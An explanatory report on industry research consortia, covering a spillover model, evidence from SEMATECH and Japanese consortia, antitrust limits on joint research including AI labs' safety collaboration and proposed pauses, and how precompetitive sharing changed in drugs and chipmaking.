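Firms that choose together maximise their combined profit, so each also counts what its research does to the other. This adds 2β − 1 to 2 − β, which makes 1 + β. The condition becomes γx = 2(1 + β)q/3, and the result is

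x (together) = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two amounts are equal when β is one half, and choosing together raises research only if β is higher. The table shows the results for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, together | Fall in unit cost, alone | Fall in unit cost, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
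| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |

When little of the benefit of a firm's research leaks to its rival, research is largely a way to take the rival's sales, so firms that plan together do less of it. At β = 0.2, planning together raises each firm's profit from 12.3 to 13.2, but customers pay about 0.8 more per unit. When most of the benefit leaks, a firm choosing alone does too little research because its rival gets so much of the value. At β = 0.8, planning together raises each firm's profit from 16.2 to 17.4 and lowers the price by about 1.6, so customers gain too.

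The firms might also share all their results (β = 1). If they set their research budgets together, each does 4.0 units of research and their unit costs fall by 8. If each decides for itself how much to contribute, each does only 1.43 units and costs fall by 2.86, a smaller drop than when the firms worked separately. Flamm and Wang also conclude from later models that a joint laboratory increases useful research if its members commit to funding it, but can reduce it if they are free to contribute as little as they like.

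In the model both firms join the consortium, but SEMATECH left out much of the industry. Its members also planned only part of their research together and competed on the rest, and the government subsidised the joint part. The model assumes that research always succeeds and that the two firms never make the same discovery twice, so it cannot show the savings from avoiding duplication. It also assumes that a firm can use its rival's results without doing any research of its own. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests this is unrealistic.

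### Better firms tend to join

Comparing members' patents with those of other firms would be misleading, because firms that join consortia are often already better at research. Sakakibara reports in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that Japanese firms were more likely to join a government-sponsored consortium if they already had strong research, had joined others before and met many other firms in their product markets. Such firms might have produced more patents anyway, which economists call the selection problem.

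Suppose members averaged 10 patents a year before a consortium began and 13 afterwards, while other firms went from 6 to 8. The members' lead grew from 4 patents a year to 5, so 1 patent a year is a much better estimate of the consortium's effect than the full gap of 5 in the later years. Economists call this comparison of changes difference-in-differences. Many studies use a related method, firm fixed effects, which compares each firm with its own past and so removes any lasting difference between firms.

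Neither method helps if members were about to change for another reason. A firm may join a laser consortium because it has already decided to expand its laser research, which would have increased its patents anyway. Spillovers can make the estimate too low. If a consortium's results leak so widely that every firm gains 2 patents a year, the gap between members and other firms does not change, and the estimated effect is zero.

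### SEMATECH and its members' research spending

In 1996 Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies, using annual accounts from 1970 to 1993. They studied only companies whose main business was chips, so their sample of 71 included just 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members and left out IBM and Hewlett-Packard, among others. This is a serious gap because Horrigan's study of share prices suggested that members that both made and used chips gained the most.

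The table shows average research spending as a percentage of sales.

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Other companies | 7.4 | 11.3 |

Members' research spending rose after they joined, but other companies' spending rose much faster. Some of the other companies' increase may have come from new companies replacing older ones that did less research. Irwin and Klenow therefore used firm fixed effects, and adjusted for each company's age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes. They concluded that membership had reduced research spending, including dues, by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. The reduction was about $300 million for the six members together in 1991, when they spent $2.2 billion on research.

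The study only partly solved the selection problem. It used fixed effects to account for lasting differences between companies. It also tried to use company size to separate the effect of joining SEMATECH from the reasons for joining, since larger companies had more to gain from membership, but size turned out to be of little use for this.

Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their research budgets. Only five replied. Three said their total spending had not changed, and two said that SEMATECH had made their research more efficient, so they could spend less.

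### Less duplication or less effort?

A fall in research spending can be good news if firms have stopped paying separately for the same work, as in the earlier example of the shared measurement tool. Irwin and Klenow think this happened at SEMATECH.

Joint research can produce large savings even if it is only slightly useful to each member. Suppose 14 equal members each pay 1 per cent of their sales and the government doubles the total. The consortium's budget is then 28 per cent of one member's sales. If each dollar it spends replaces 9 cents of a member's own research, that member saves about 2.5 per cent of sales, or about 1.5 per cent after dues. This net saving is within the range Irwin and Klenow estimated.

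Spending can also fall because firms try less hard to outdo one another, as in the model when β is 0.2. In another 1996 article, *Sematech: Purpose and Performance*, Irwin and Klenow say that most of what chipmakers learn in production stays within the firm, although a significant part reaches other firms. If research spreads to a similar extent, β may have been below one half, and planning together could have reduced innovation as well as spending.

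Less duplication seems more likely in SEMATECH's case. The firms in the model agree on all their research, but SEMATECH's members could spend as much as they liked outside the consortium. A member that cut its own work on a promising chip design would still have risked losing sales to another member.

If SEMATECH's members had simply stopped duplicating research, their profits should have risen by about as much as their research spending fell. Irwin and Klenow found that members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other companies, several times the fall in research spending. They considered this broadly consistent with less duplication, but most of the increase must have had another cause. Members' productivity growth also rose, from 9.6 to 13.1 per cent a year, while other companies' fell from 9.2 to 8.9 per cent. But productivity varied so much from year to year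 that Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether SEMATECH was responsible.

Flamm and Wang point out that even a consortium that only removes duplication can raise research spending. Suppose two firms each need the same $60 million of preliminary research before they can start a private project that costs $20 million and earns $70 million. Alone, each would spend $80 million to earn $70 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $50 million and makes a $20 million profit. Their combined spending rises from zero to $100 million. An increase in spending would therefore not prove that a consortium had overcome the problem of spillovers, and a decrease would not prove that spillovers were unimportant.

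Irwin and Klenow argued that avoiding duplication is no reason for governments to subsidise a consortium, because firms already profit from doing it. Flamm and Wang replied that an invention can be worth much more to society than to its inventor even if no knowledge leaks to other firms, since an inventor usually cannot charge each user what the invention is worth to them. Some worthwhile research will therefore not happen without a subsidy. This is a good reason not to rule out subsidies, but it does not show that SEMATECH needed one.

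### How reliable the SEMATECH estimates are

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's data and could not reproduce many of their results. They found that the published article had swapped the estimates for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets, and had misstated the size of one estimate. When they recalculated the effect on research as a share of sales for the whole period, they got a fall of 1.5 percentage points if they gave large companies more weight, and almost exactly zero if they weighted all companies equally.

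The comparison group was also a poor match. Of the 71 companies, 12 did not make or design chips, and 11 more made only simple components such as single transistors. All six SEMATECH members were among the 11 companies that made a broad range of chips. When Flamm and Wang compared members only with other companies in that group, they still found a fall in spending in most versions of the calculation, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

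They then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. The results became less precise, even though there was more data. When they gave large companies more weight, they estimated that members' research spending fell by between 2.3 and 3.7 per cent of sales. When they weighted all companies equally, the estimates ranged from a rise of 1.2 per cent to a fall of 6.5 per cent, depending on which companies they included. One likely reason for the lost precision is that SEMATECH kept changing what it did, so its effect in 1989 may have been quite different from its effect in 1997.

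Flamm and Wang also studied the equipment and materials companies that worked with SEMATECH. Most of their estimates suggested that these suppliers increased their research, as one might expect given how much SEMATECH spent on them, but again the effect could have been zero.

They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they had little confidence in the exact figure. They gave more weight to the members' willingness to keep paying after the federal subsidy ended. However, companies will also pay for something that raises their profits without making them more innovative.

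Flamm and Wang describe a different approach by Link, Teece and Finan, who estimated the rate of return that members had earned on a sample of projects SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This is closer to what a member wants to know, but it leaves out the effect on members' total research spending and any benefit to the rest of society. The estimate may also be too high, because it covers only completed projects and SEMATECH might have abandoned its least successful ones.

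Individual members' estimates of their own returns could be very high. Intel believed that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, according to a 1992 article that Irwin and Klenow cite. It was paying SEMATECH about $17 million a year, which would come to $85 million over five years. But Intel could not observe how much its yields would have improved without SEMATECH.

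### Spending and patents in Japanese consortia

Japan's government sponsored at least 237 research consortia between 1959 and 1992, so researchers can compare many consortia and study firms that joined several of them. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) counts how many consortia each firm belonged to in each year from 1983 to 1989 and examines how that number was related to the firm's research spending and the number of US patents it obtained.

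Their results on spending show why selection matters. When they compared firms with one another as well as with their own past, each additional consortium was associated with about 1.4 per cent more research spending. When they compared each firm only with its own past, the increase was less than 0.1 per cent, which is practically zero. Firms that spent more on research joined more consortia, but these results give little evidence that joining made them spend more. Branstetter and Sakakibara had concluded in a 1997 working paper that frequent participation did increase spending, even after allowing for the possibility that more productive firms chose to participate more often.

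The evidence on patents is stronger. Among firms with the same research spending, each extra consortium a firm belonged to was associated with about 2.9 per cent more US patents. Comparing each firm only with its own past lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The working paper attributes part of the gain to firms learning more from one another inside the consortia.

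SEMATECH's members seem to have cut their research spending, but the Japanese firms did not. Sakakibara's distinction between two reasons for joining a consortium may help explain the difference. Firms with similar abilities tend to join to share costs, and can then spend less, while firms with different abilities tend to join to learn from each other, and may have to do more research of their own to use what they learn. In a theoretical model, Sakakibara shows how joining a consortium that spans many industries can lead firms to spend more on research. SEMATECH's members were all chipmakers, while many Japanese consortia brought together firms from different industries.

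### A closer comparison with firms that stayed out

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) deals better with selection. It covers about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the types of patent that matched each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted how many of these patents each member took out before, during and after the project, and did the same for other Japanese firms that did a lot of research but had not joined.

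Members and non-members both took out more patents in a consortium's subject after it began, but members' patents rose by more. Non-members' patents may have risen because they benefited from the consortium's results, or because the government chose subjects that were already growing quickly. In the calculation that best removed lasting differences between firms, members gained about 5 per cent more US patents than non-members, and the advantage persisted.

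Simpler calculations suggested a much larger effect. In the year the consortium began, members were already taking out about 60 per cent more patents in the subject than other firms with similar records. Joint research could hardly have produced so many patents so quickly, so most of this gap was probably due to which firms had joined. The 5 per cent estimate is more believable, although it too would be wrong if firms joined just as they were about to expand their work on the subject.

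The timing of the patents suggests that some firms were holding back discoveries. Members' lead over other firms shrank as many consortia were ending, then grew sharply. Until 1990, patents that came directly from a consortium's research usually belonged to the consortium, not to the firm that made the discovery. A firm could avoid this by waiting to apply for a patent until the consortium had ended. Firms may instead have needed those extra years to build on what they had learned. If they were holding discoveries back, the ownership rule discouraged members from sharing their best results while they were still working together.

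Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because some are worthless and firms keep many discoveries secret. For Japanese firms, US patents are a better guide than Japanese ones, because a firm would usually apply abroad only for its more promising ideas.

### Which consortia did best

In the same study, Branstetter and Sakakibara tested the theory's predictions about which kinds of consortium would be most successful. They could not observe spillovers directly, so they measured how similar members' existing patents were, on a scale from 0 to 1, because firms that work on the same technologies should find it easier to use one another's results. Where members were 0.2 more similar, they gained about 14 per cent more US patents.

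This result held when Branstetter and Sakakibara compared the same firm in different consortia, and when they compared members of the same consortium. Firms whose technology was closest to that of the other members gained the most. These findings make it unlikely that the result merely reflects better firms or more promising subjects.

Theory predicts that firms gain less from joint research if their partners are also their rivals, because competition passes much of the saving on to customers. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured this rivalry by how often consortium members competed in 591 narrowly defined product markets. In several of their calculations, consortia whose members competed more often had fewer patents. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared members of the same consortium, and it changed direction in a smaller dataset. The evidence that rivals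 make poor research partners is therefore fairly weak.

Consortia that did more basic research also had better results. Research managers rated how basic each project was on a five-point scale, and an extra half point was associated with roughly a third more patents. That is surprisingly large, given that the average effect of joining was only about 5 per cent. Every member of a consortium had the same score, so the study could not compare members of the same consortium, as it did for technology. Some of the difference may arise because the more basic projects were in fields where patenting was growing quickly anyway.

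Other features of consortia seemed to matter less. It made no clear difference whether members worked in a central laboratory under tight control or did the research separately. Members of consortia with a wider mix of industries did not produce more patents, even if such a mix encourages firms to spend more on research.

A larger budget also had little effect, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. That conclusion may be too strong. They knew only each consortium's total budget and generally had to assume that it was divided equally among members and years, and errors in that assumption can hide a real effect. They also could not see how much members were spending on their own parallel research.

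These results suggest that the ideal consortium consists of firms that use similar technologies but sell different products. Japan's government often tried to bring such firms together. SEMATECH's members used similar technologies, but many sold competing chips, which may be partly why they would not share their manufacturing recipes.

### How far the Japanese results apply elsewhere

Japanese firms in this period had unusually good reasons to join consortia. Researchers at large companies usually stayed with one employer for life, so firms could not learn from rivals by hiring their staff. Firms rarely bought one another, and their links with universities were weak. Sakakibara thinks consortia made up for the lack of these ways to exchange knowledge. American firms already had most of them, so they might gain less from a similar consortium.

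All the consortia in these studies also had government sponsors. Firms often did not publicize private consortia, to avoid revealing what they were working on, so there is no reliable list of them. The government-sponsored consortia may have attracted different firms or chosen less commercial subjects than private ones.

A later study of Japanese robotics found a larger effect. Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura examined 25 years of government-sponsored robotics research and found that firms' research productivity rose by 13 per cent after they took part, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The study considered the quality of patents as well as their number, so filing many trivial patents would not make a consortium look successful. But the result comes from one technology in one country, and cannot show that consortia in general have become more effective.

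### Testing the effect of drug consortia

The evaluations of the SGC and IMI described earlier did not estimate how much taking part increased companies' innovation. Large drug companies often join many projects, so researchers could use an approach like the Japanese studies'. For example, they could check whether a company's toxicity research improved more after it joined a toxicity project than its research on subjects where it had joined no project.

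Patent counts would be a poor measure of innovation for some of these consortia. The SGC forbids patents on its results, so a count would miss its own discoveries but include a drug that a company designed using a published protein structure. Better measures might be how many companies start drug programmes on a protein, or how many patients they need for a trial.

Comparing members with non-members would also miss much of the benefit when results are public. If ten companies benefit equally from a structure the SGC publishes, but only five of them paid for it, members will seem to have gained nothing. The comparison of similar proteins suggested earlier would measure the benefit to everyone, but not whether companies gained anything by paying.

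Such a study would need many years of data. Branstetter and Sakakibara followed patents for up to 15 years after each consortium began. IMI's second phase funded almost as many projects as the Japanese study covered, but those projects started in the mid-2010s or later, so it is too early to see their full effect on new medicines.

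## Antitrust law and the evidence on collusion

Competitors who plan research together can also agree to do less of it, produce less or charge more. American and European law therefore protect joint research only within limits. AI developers can probably test one another's models for dangers without breaking the law, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to slow down together.

### How joint research can harm customers

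Firms that plan their research together may do less of it, as they do in the earlier model when few discoveries leak between them. In 1969 the US Justice Department alleged that the big American carmakers had used a joint research agreement to delay devices that reduce pollution, without fear that a rival would install them first. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

Members may also agree on how to use the results, for example to launch new products on the same date or limit how many they make. Consortium meetings can reveal members' costs and prices too. SEMATECH reduced this risk by keeping its comparisons of factories anonymous.

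### The American research acts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Customers and competitors who sue and win normally receive three times their losses.

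Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that these penalties were discouraging useful research. In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Members can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law.

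To qualify for reduced damages, the members of a joint venture must file a notice within 90 days of signing their agreement. The notice must name the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives, and the members must report later changes in membership. The government then publishes a general description of the planned work. If a court later finds that conduct covered by the notice illegally cost the venture's customers $10 million, the members owe $10 million instead of $30 million. Joint production must meet further conditions, including having its main factories in the United States.

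The act does not cover everything that members of a venture might do together. It excludes:

- exchanging information on costs, sales or prices that the venture does not reasonably need
- agreeing to restrict how members market or distribute their products, with some exceptions
- dividing markets between competitors
- restricting members' other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to protect the venture's secrets or results

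These activities are not automatically illegal, but the act does not protect them, so ordinary antitrust law applies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that the act guarantees rule-of-reason review to people making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify.

The FTC and the Justice Department gave companies further guidance in 2000, in guidelines that included "safety zones" for ventures very unlikely to do harm. A research venture qualified if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. A consortium of every leading company in a field would usually fail that test. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on an update in July 2026.

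### The European exemption

The European Union generally bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts joint research that meets certain conditions. Its current block exemption took effect in July 2023 and runs until mid-2035. Partners must normally have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. If they already compete, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25 per cent when they sign. They lose the exemption if they fix prices, limit output (with a few exceptions), or prevent one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

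A venture that does not qualify can still be lawful, but its members have to assess its legality on its own facts. The American act has no market-share limit, so it offers more certainty to a consortium of large competitors.

### Do research ventures help firms collude?

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, by Goeree and Helland, tests whether firms use research ventures as cover for fixing prices. It relies on a change in how the Justice Department treated cartel members who confessed. From August 1993, the first company to report its cartel automatically escaped prosecution if no investigation had begun. This made collusion riskier, because any member could save itself by informing on the others, but it did not change the benefits of sharing research. If firms joined ventures only to do research, the new policy should not have affected whether they joined.

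The study combined records of ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 with companies' accounts, and allowed for differences in the companies' research spending and other characteristics. After the change, companies in telecommunications, computers and semiconductors, and oil refining were about 27 to 34 per cent less likely to join a venture. Sovinsky, who had earlier published as Goeree, extended the study in a 2022 article with the same title.

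The size of the fall suggests that collusion was part of the appeal of some ventures. But it is not direct evidence that any particular venture fixed prices, and other things changed in the 1990s. Cautious lawyers may also have told innocent companies to avoid meetings with competitors. The research act was extended to production only two months before the leniency change, but that does not explain the fall, because it should have encouraged companies to join.

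Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, examined how members' market shares changed. A research venture that lowers its members' costs should help them win customers. If the members instead use it to raise prices, they will probably lose customers to firms outside it.

Suppose four identical firms each make the same product for $20 a unit, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm decides how much to make, taking the others' output as given. Two of the firms then form a venture.

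| What the two members do | Price ($) | Members' combined market share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 50% |
| Cut their unit costs by $5 and keep competing | 38 | 56% |
| Collude without cutting costs | 45 | 33% |

A fall in members' market share is a sign of collusion, but a rise does not rule it out, because a large enough cost saving could hide collusion's effect on market share.

The three economists applied this test to ventures registered under the American act. They found that members' market shares tended to fall when direct competitors were linked through several ventures at once, which suggests that these networks helped firms collude. Ventures between firms that did not compete seemed to make their members more efficient.

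Struggling firms may be more likely to form ventures, as American chipmakers did when they were losing customers to Japanese firms. The study tried to correct for this, but such corrections are rarely perfect. Its results still fit the Japanese evidence that the best research partners use similar technologies and sell different products. They also suggest regulators should look together at all the ventures that connect a group of competitors, since each may look harmless by itself.

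### Sharing safety research in AI

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has examined how American antitrust law might apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. He thinks that joint safety tests, reports of dangerous incidents and models built together for testing are unlikely to raise serious concerns. If someone sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well allow the work. Much of this work also fits the research act's definition of a joint venture, which includes experiments and the exchange of research information.

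Companies could still break the law while trying to make AI safer. For example, two developers might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, to fund more safety research. That would be price fixing, and their good intentions would not be a defence. They might also avoid duplicating work by agreeing that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, which would illegally divide the market.

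Sharing technical information is harder to judge. Developers can usually discuss how to test a model for dangerous behaviour without mentioning release dates or prices. But a company that tests a competitor's unreleased model may learn what the competitor is about to sell. A trusted intermediary, like the one in the European Lead Factory, could run the test and report only the safety results.

Felstead worries mainly that uncertainty about antitrust law will stop companies from doing work that is probably legal. Even a company that eventually wins may spend years in court. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he suggests that antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines listing the kinds of safety work they would accept. A developer can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific project. Neither step would prevent private plaintiffs from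 suing, so full protection would require a new law.

Congress created a possible model in 2015 with an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier AI. Under the draft, the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

### Agreeing to slow development

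An agreement to pause is much riskier than joint research because it limits what companies develop and sell. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer and its competitors should stop work on similar models until they have made those models safe. The table summarises how Felstead assesses four versions of this plan.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
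|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor and pauses when it reports a failure | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A law orders companies to pause | None for obeying the law |

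A company that pauses alone may fall behind, so each wants to know that the others will pause too. But as Felstead writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. The research act is unlikely to help, because it does not protect restrictions on members' products or separate research.

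Companies might argue that a pause makes the public safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by independent tests, because an AI disaster could harm people who had never bought the product. Companies can't rely on that until a court has decided such a case.

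### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In a footnote, he suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. He also described his request as a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

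Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he saw no need for a waiver to do this. Business Today also mentions the three companies' plans for an industry standards body. Lehane and Amodei do not necessarily disagree about the law, because Lehane was talking about safety work, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development.

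On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He believed the combination would protect established companies from new competitors, but stressed that this was his personal opinion. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on collaboration, so he is not against all such guidance.

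Two days later Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said the administration was considering whether to update its 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The guidance tells companies they can generally share technical information about threats. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

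Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also thought an exemption unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes his view that the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". His view is a good argument against a waiver for sharing information about threats, but it does not settle whether competitors may agree to delay their models.

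David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that they had a duopoly in the most advanced AI and could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. Each company can legally slow down on its own, but the Sherman Act might prohibit an agreement between them. If they do have a duopoly, a court would have more reason to worry about the agreement's effect on customers.

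On 18 September, before the agencies had decided, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, citing Amodei's essay and other executives' public support for it. The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for the same idea is much weaker evidence of that than a signed contract. But the case shows that companies can face a lawsuit even if the government takes no action.

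The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, this time proposing principles for legislation. They include a limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). If Congress imposed such a limit, companies could obey it without an antitrust waiver. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which required no agreement with anyone else.

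## How the precompetitive boundary moves as an industry matures

How much rivals share depends less on their industry's age than on who threatens them, who supplies them and how soon the research will earn money. Companies may share more as their industry ages, because skills that once set them apart become routine. Drug companies have broadly done so since the 1990s, when they began paying for public gene data. Leading chipmakers, however, gave up their joint roadmap after planning their technology together for more than 20 years.

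### Paying to keep genes public

In the early 1990s, biotechnology companies were collecting and trying to patent expressed sequence tags, short DNA sequences that each identify a gene. Drug companies risked having to pay for access to the genes they wanted to study. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* describes their different reactions. In May 1993, SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay $125 million for exclusive access to one company's collection. Ten months later, Hoffmann-La Roche invested $70 million in a partnership with another company to find genes linked to diabetes and obesity.

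In September 1994 Merck did the opposite and launched the Merck Gene Index, with an initial $10 million for researchers at Washington University and elsewhere to produce the same kind of data and put it in public databases. The researchers were soon publishing tags as fast as any private company could produce them, which left much less for anyone to patent.

Merck paid to make gene data public. It made its money from medicines, so it lost little by letting rivals see a list of genes, and it no longer had to worry that one of them would control the list. SmithKline Beecham paid for private access, presumably because it thought it could use the data before others did. The two companies were in the same industry and faced the same threat at almost the same time, so the industry's age cannot explain their different choices.

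By 1999 more companies had adopted Merck's approach. Interest had moved to single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people's DNA differs by a single letter, and the SNP Consortium set out to publish 300,000 of them in two years. According to *Openness as infrastructure*, the consortium had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually reached 1.8 million. The project cost more than $50 million, or roughly $28 per SNP, and companies paid most of it.

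Drug companies later helped pay for public protein structures, chemical probes and better ways of measuring disease in trials. They shared whichever tools they needed at the time, so the boundary did not move steadily from the laboratory towards the patient. ADNI began measuring Alzheimer's in 2004, five years before the SGC published its plan for patent-free probes. Companies still developed most of their drugs alone.

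### Why nobody funded Arch2POCM

Arch2POCM (short for "archipelago to proof of clinical mechanism") was an attempt to extend sharing to the drugs themselves. Aled Edwards of the SGC and Stephen Friend of Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit research organisation, promoted the idea in 2011. Companies and public funders would jointly develop drugs against proteins that nobody had yet tested as drug targets in patients, take them through phase II trials without patents, and publish the results. *Is Open-access R&D the Future of Drug Development?* (Brousseau, 2011) also mentions an intention to extend the SGC's patent-free collaboration into phase II.

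Many drugs fail in phase II because the protein they block turns out not to matter much in the disease. Under the proposal, a single public trial could reveal this about a given protein, sparing several companies from each paying to find out.

Arch2POCM's backers never raised the money, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose it costs $40 million to develop and test a drug against a new protein. If the drug works, a company that ran the trial alone gets a head start worth $500 million. If the result is public, no company gets a head start, and each of eight companies gains $120 million. The table shows one company's expected gain, in millions of dollars.

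| Chance that the drug works | Test it alone | Split the cost eight ways | Let the others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −15 | 1 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 12 |

At a 10 per cent chance of success, a company would rather test the drug alone than share the trial. At 5 per cent, no company would test it alone, so a joint trial makes sense, but free riding can stop it, as with the shared measurement tool. If two of the eight companies stay out, the other six would each pay $6.7 million for an expected benefit of $6 million.

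The SGC deals with free riding by letting paying members nominate proteins. This works for structures because the SGC can study hundreds of them. A consortium that ran clinical trials could afford only a few, so most members would be paying for another member's choice. Governments or charities could have covered the cost, but they would have had to pay for trials as well as tools.

Toledo's *New initiative to accelerate preclinical drug assays* describes a more modest proposal that SGC scientists made later. They wanted to test proteins in cells and tissue from patients, such as heart cells made from patients' skin cells, instead of testing drugs in the patients themselves. The research would stay open until it had identified active molecules and confirmed which proteins were worth pursuing. After that, anyone could invest in a product. Cells are a poorer guide than patients to whether a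 drug will work, but the plan stopped before the expensive trials that Arch2POCM had failed to fund.

### Chipmakers give up their joint roadmap

SEMATECH moved its boundary twice in about a decade. *Strategy, structure, and performance issues of precompetitive R&D consortia* (Carayannis and Alexander, 2004) describes a shift from horizontal collaboration among competing chipmakers to vertical collaboration with their suppliers, and then to a combination of the two. It classifies only the middle stage as precompetitive. SEMATECH retreated from horizontal collaboration because members would not share their manufacturing recipes. By the late 1990s, rivals were working together more closely again, including on 300-millimetre wafers.

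The national roadmap that American companies began in 1992 lasted longer and became international later that decade. Its forecasts let a supplier start work on a machine years ahead, with some confidence that chipmakers would want it and that other suppliers would have the necessary materials ready.

The last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. Paolo Gargini, who led it, counted 19 companies making the most advanced logic chips in 2001 and four by 2016. Those four could tell suppliers directly what they wanted, and had good reason not to discuss their plans in front of one another. Joint planning continued in other forms. The IEEE, an engineering society, started a roadmap that also covers computer systems, and in 2023 SRC published one that gives much attention to packaging, the methods of connecting chips to one another. But the companies with the most advanced factories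 no longer had a common timetable for making transistors smaller.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The same fall in the number of chipmakers changed how they paid for new machines. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines did, so it can draw finer patterns. In 1997, after the government cut its funding for research on the method, Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a joint company to pay for that research at three US national laboratories. Other chipmakers joined later. The venture planned to spend about $250 million to prove that the method worked, and equipment makers would then build the machines.

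The Dutch company ASML, one of those equipment makers, joined the research in 1999. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, one of the two American lithography companies that SEMATECH had supported. ASML and its suppliers then did most of the remaining development, which took much longer than expected. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC together agreed to buy 23 per cent of ASML and contribute €1.38 billion to its research. Chipmakers began using the machines for large-scale production in 2019, and ASML is still the only company that makes them.

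Rivals therefore still share the cost of this technology, but they do so by investing in one supplier and buying its machines. They don't need a joint laboratory, and each keeps its own recipes for using the machines. With so few customers, a second supplier would probably have struggled to recover its development costs.

### Drug companies respond to AlphaFold 3

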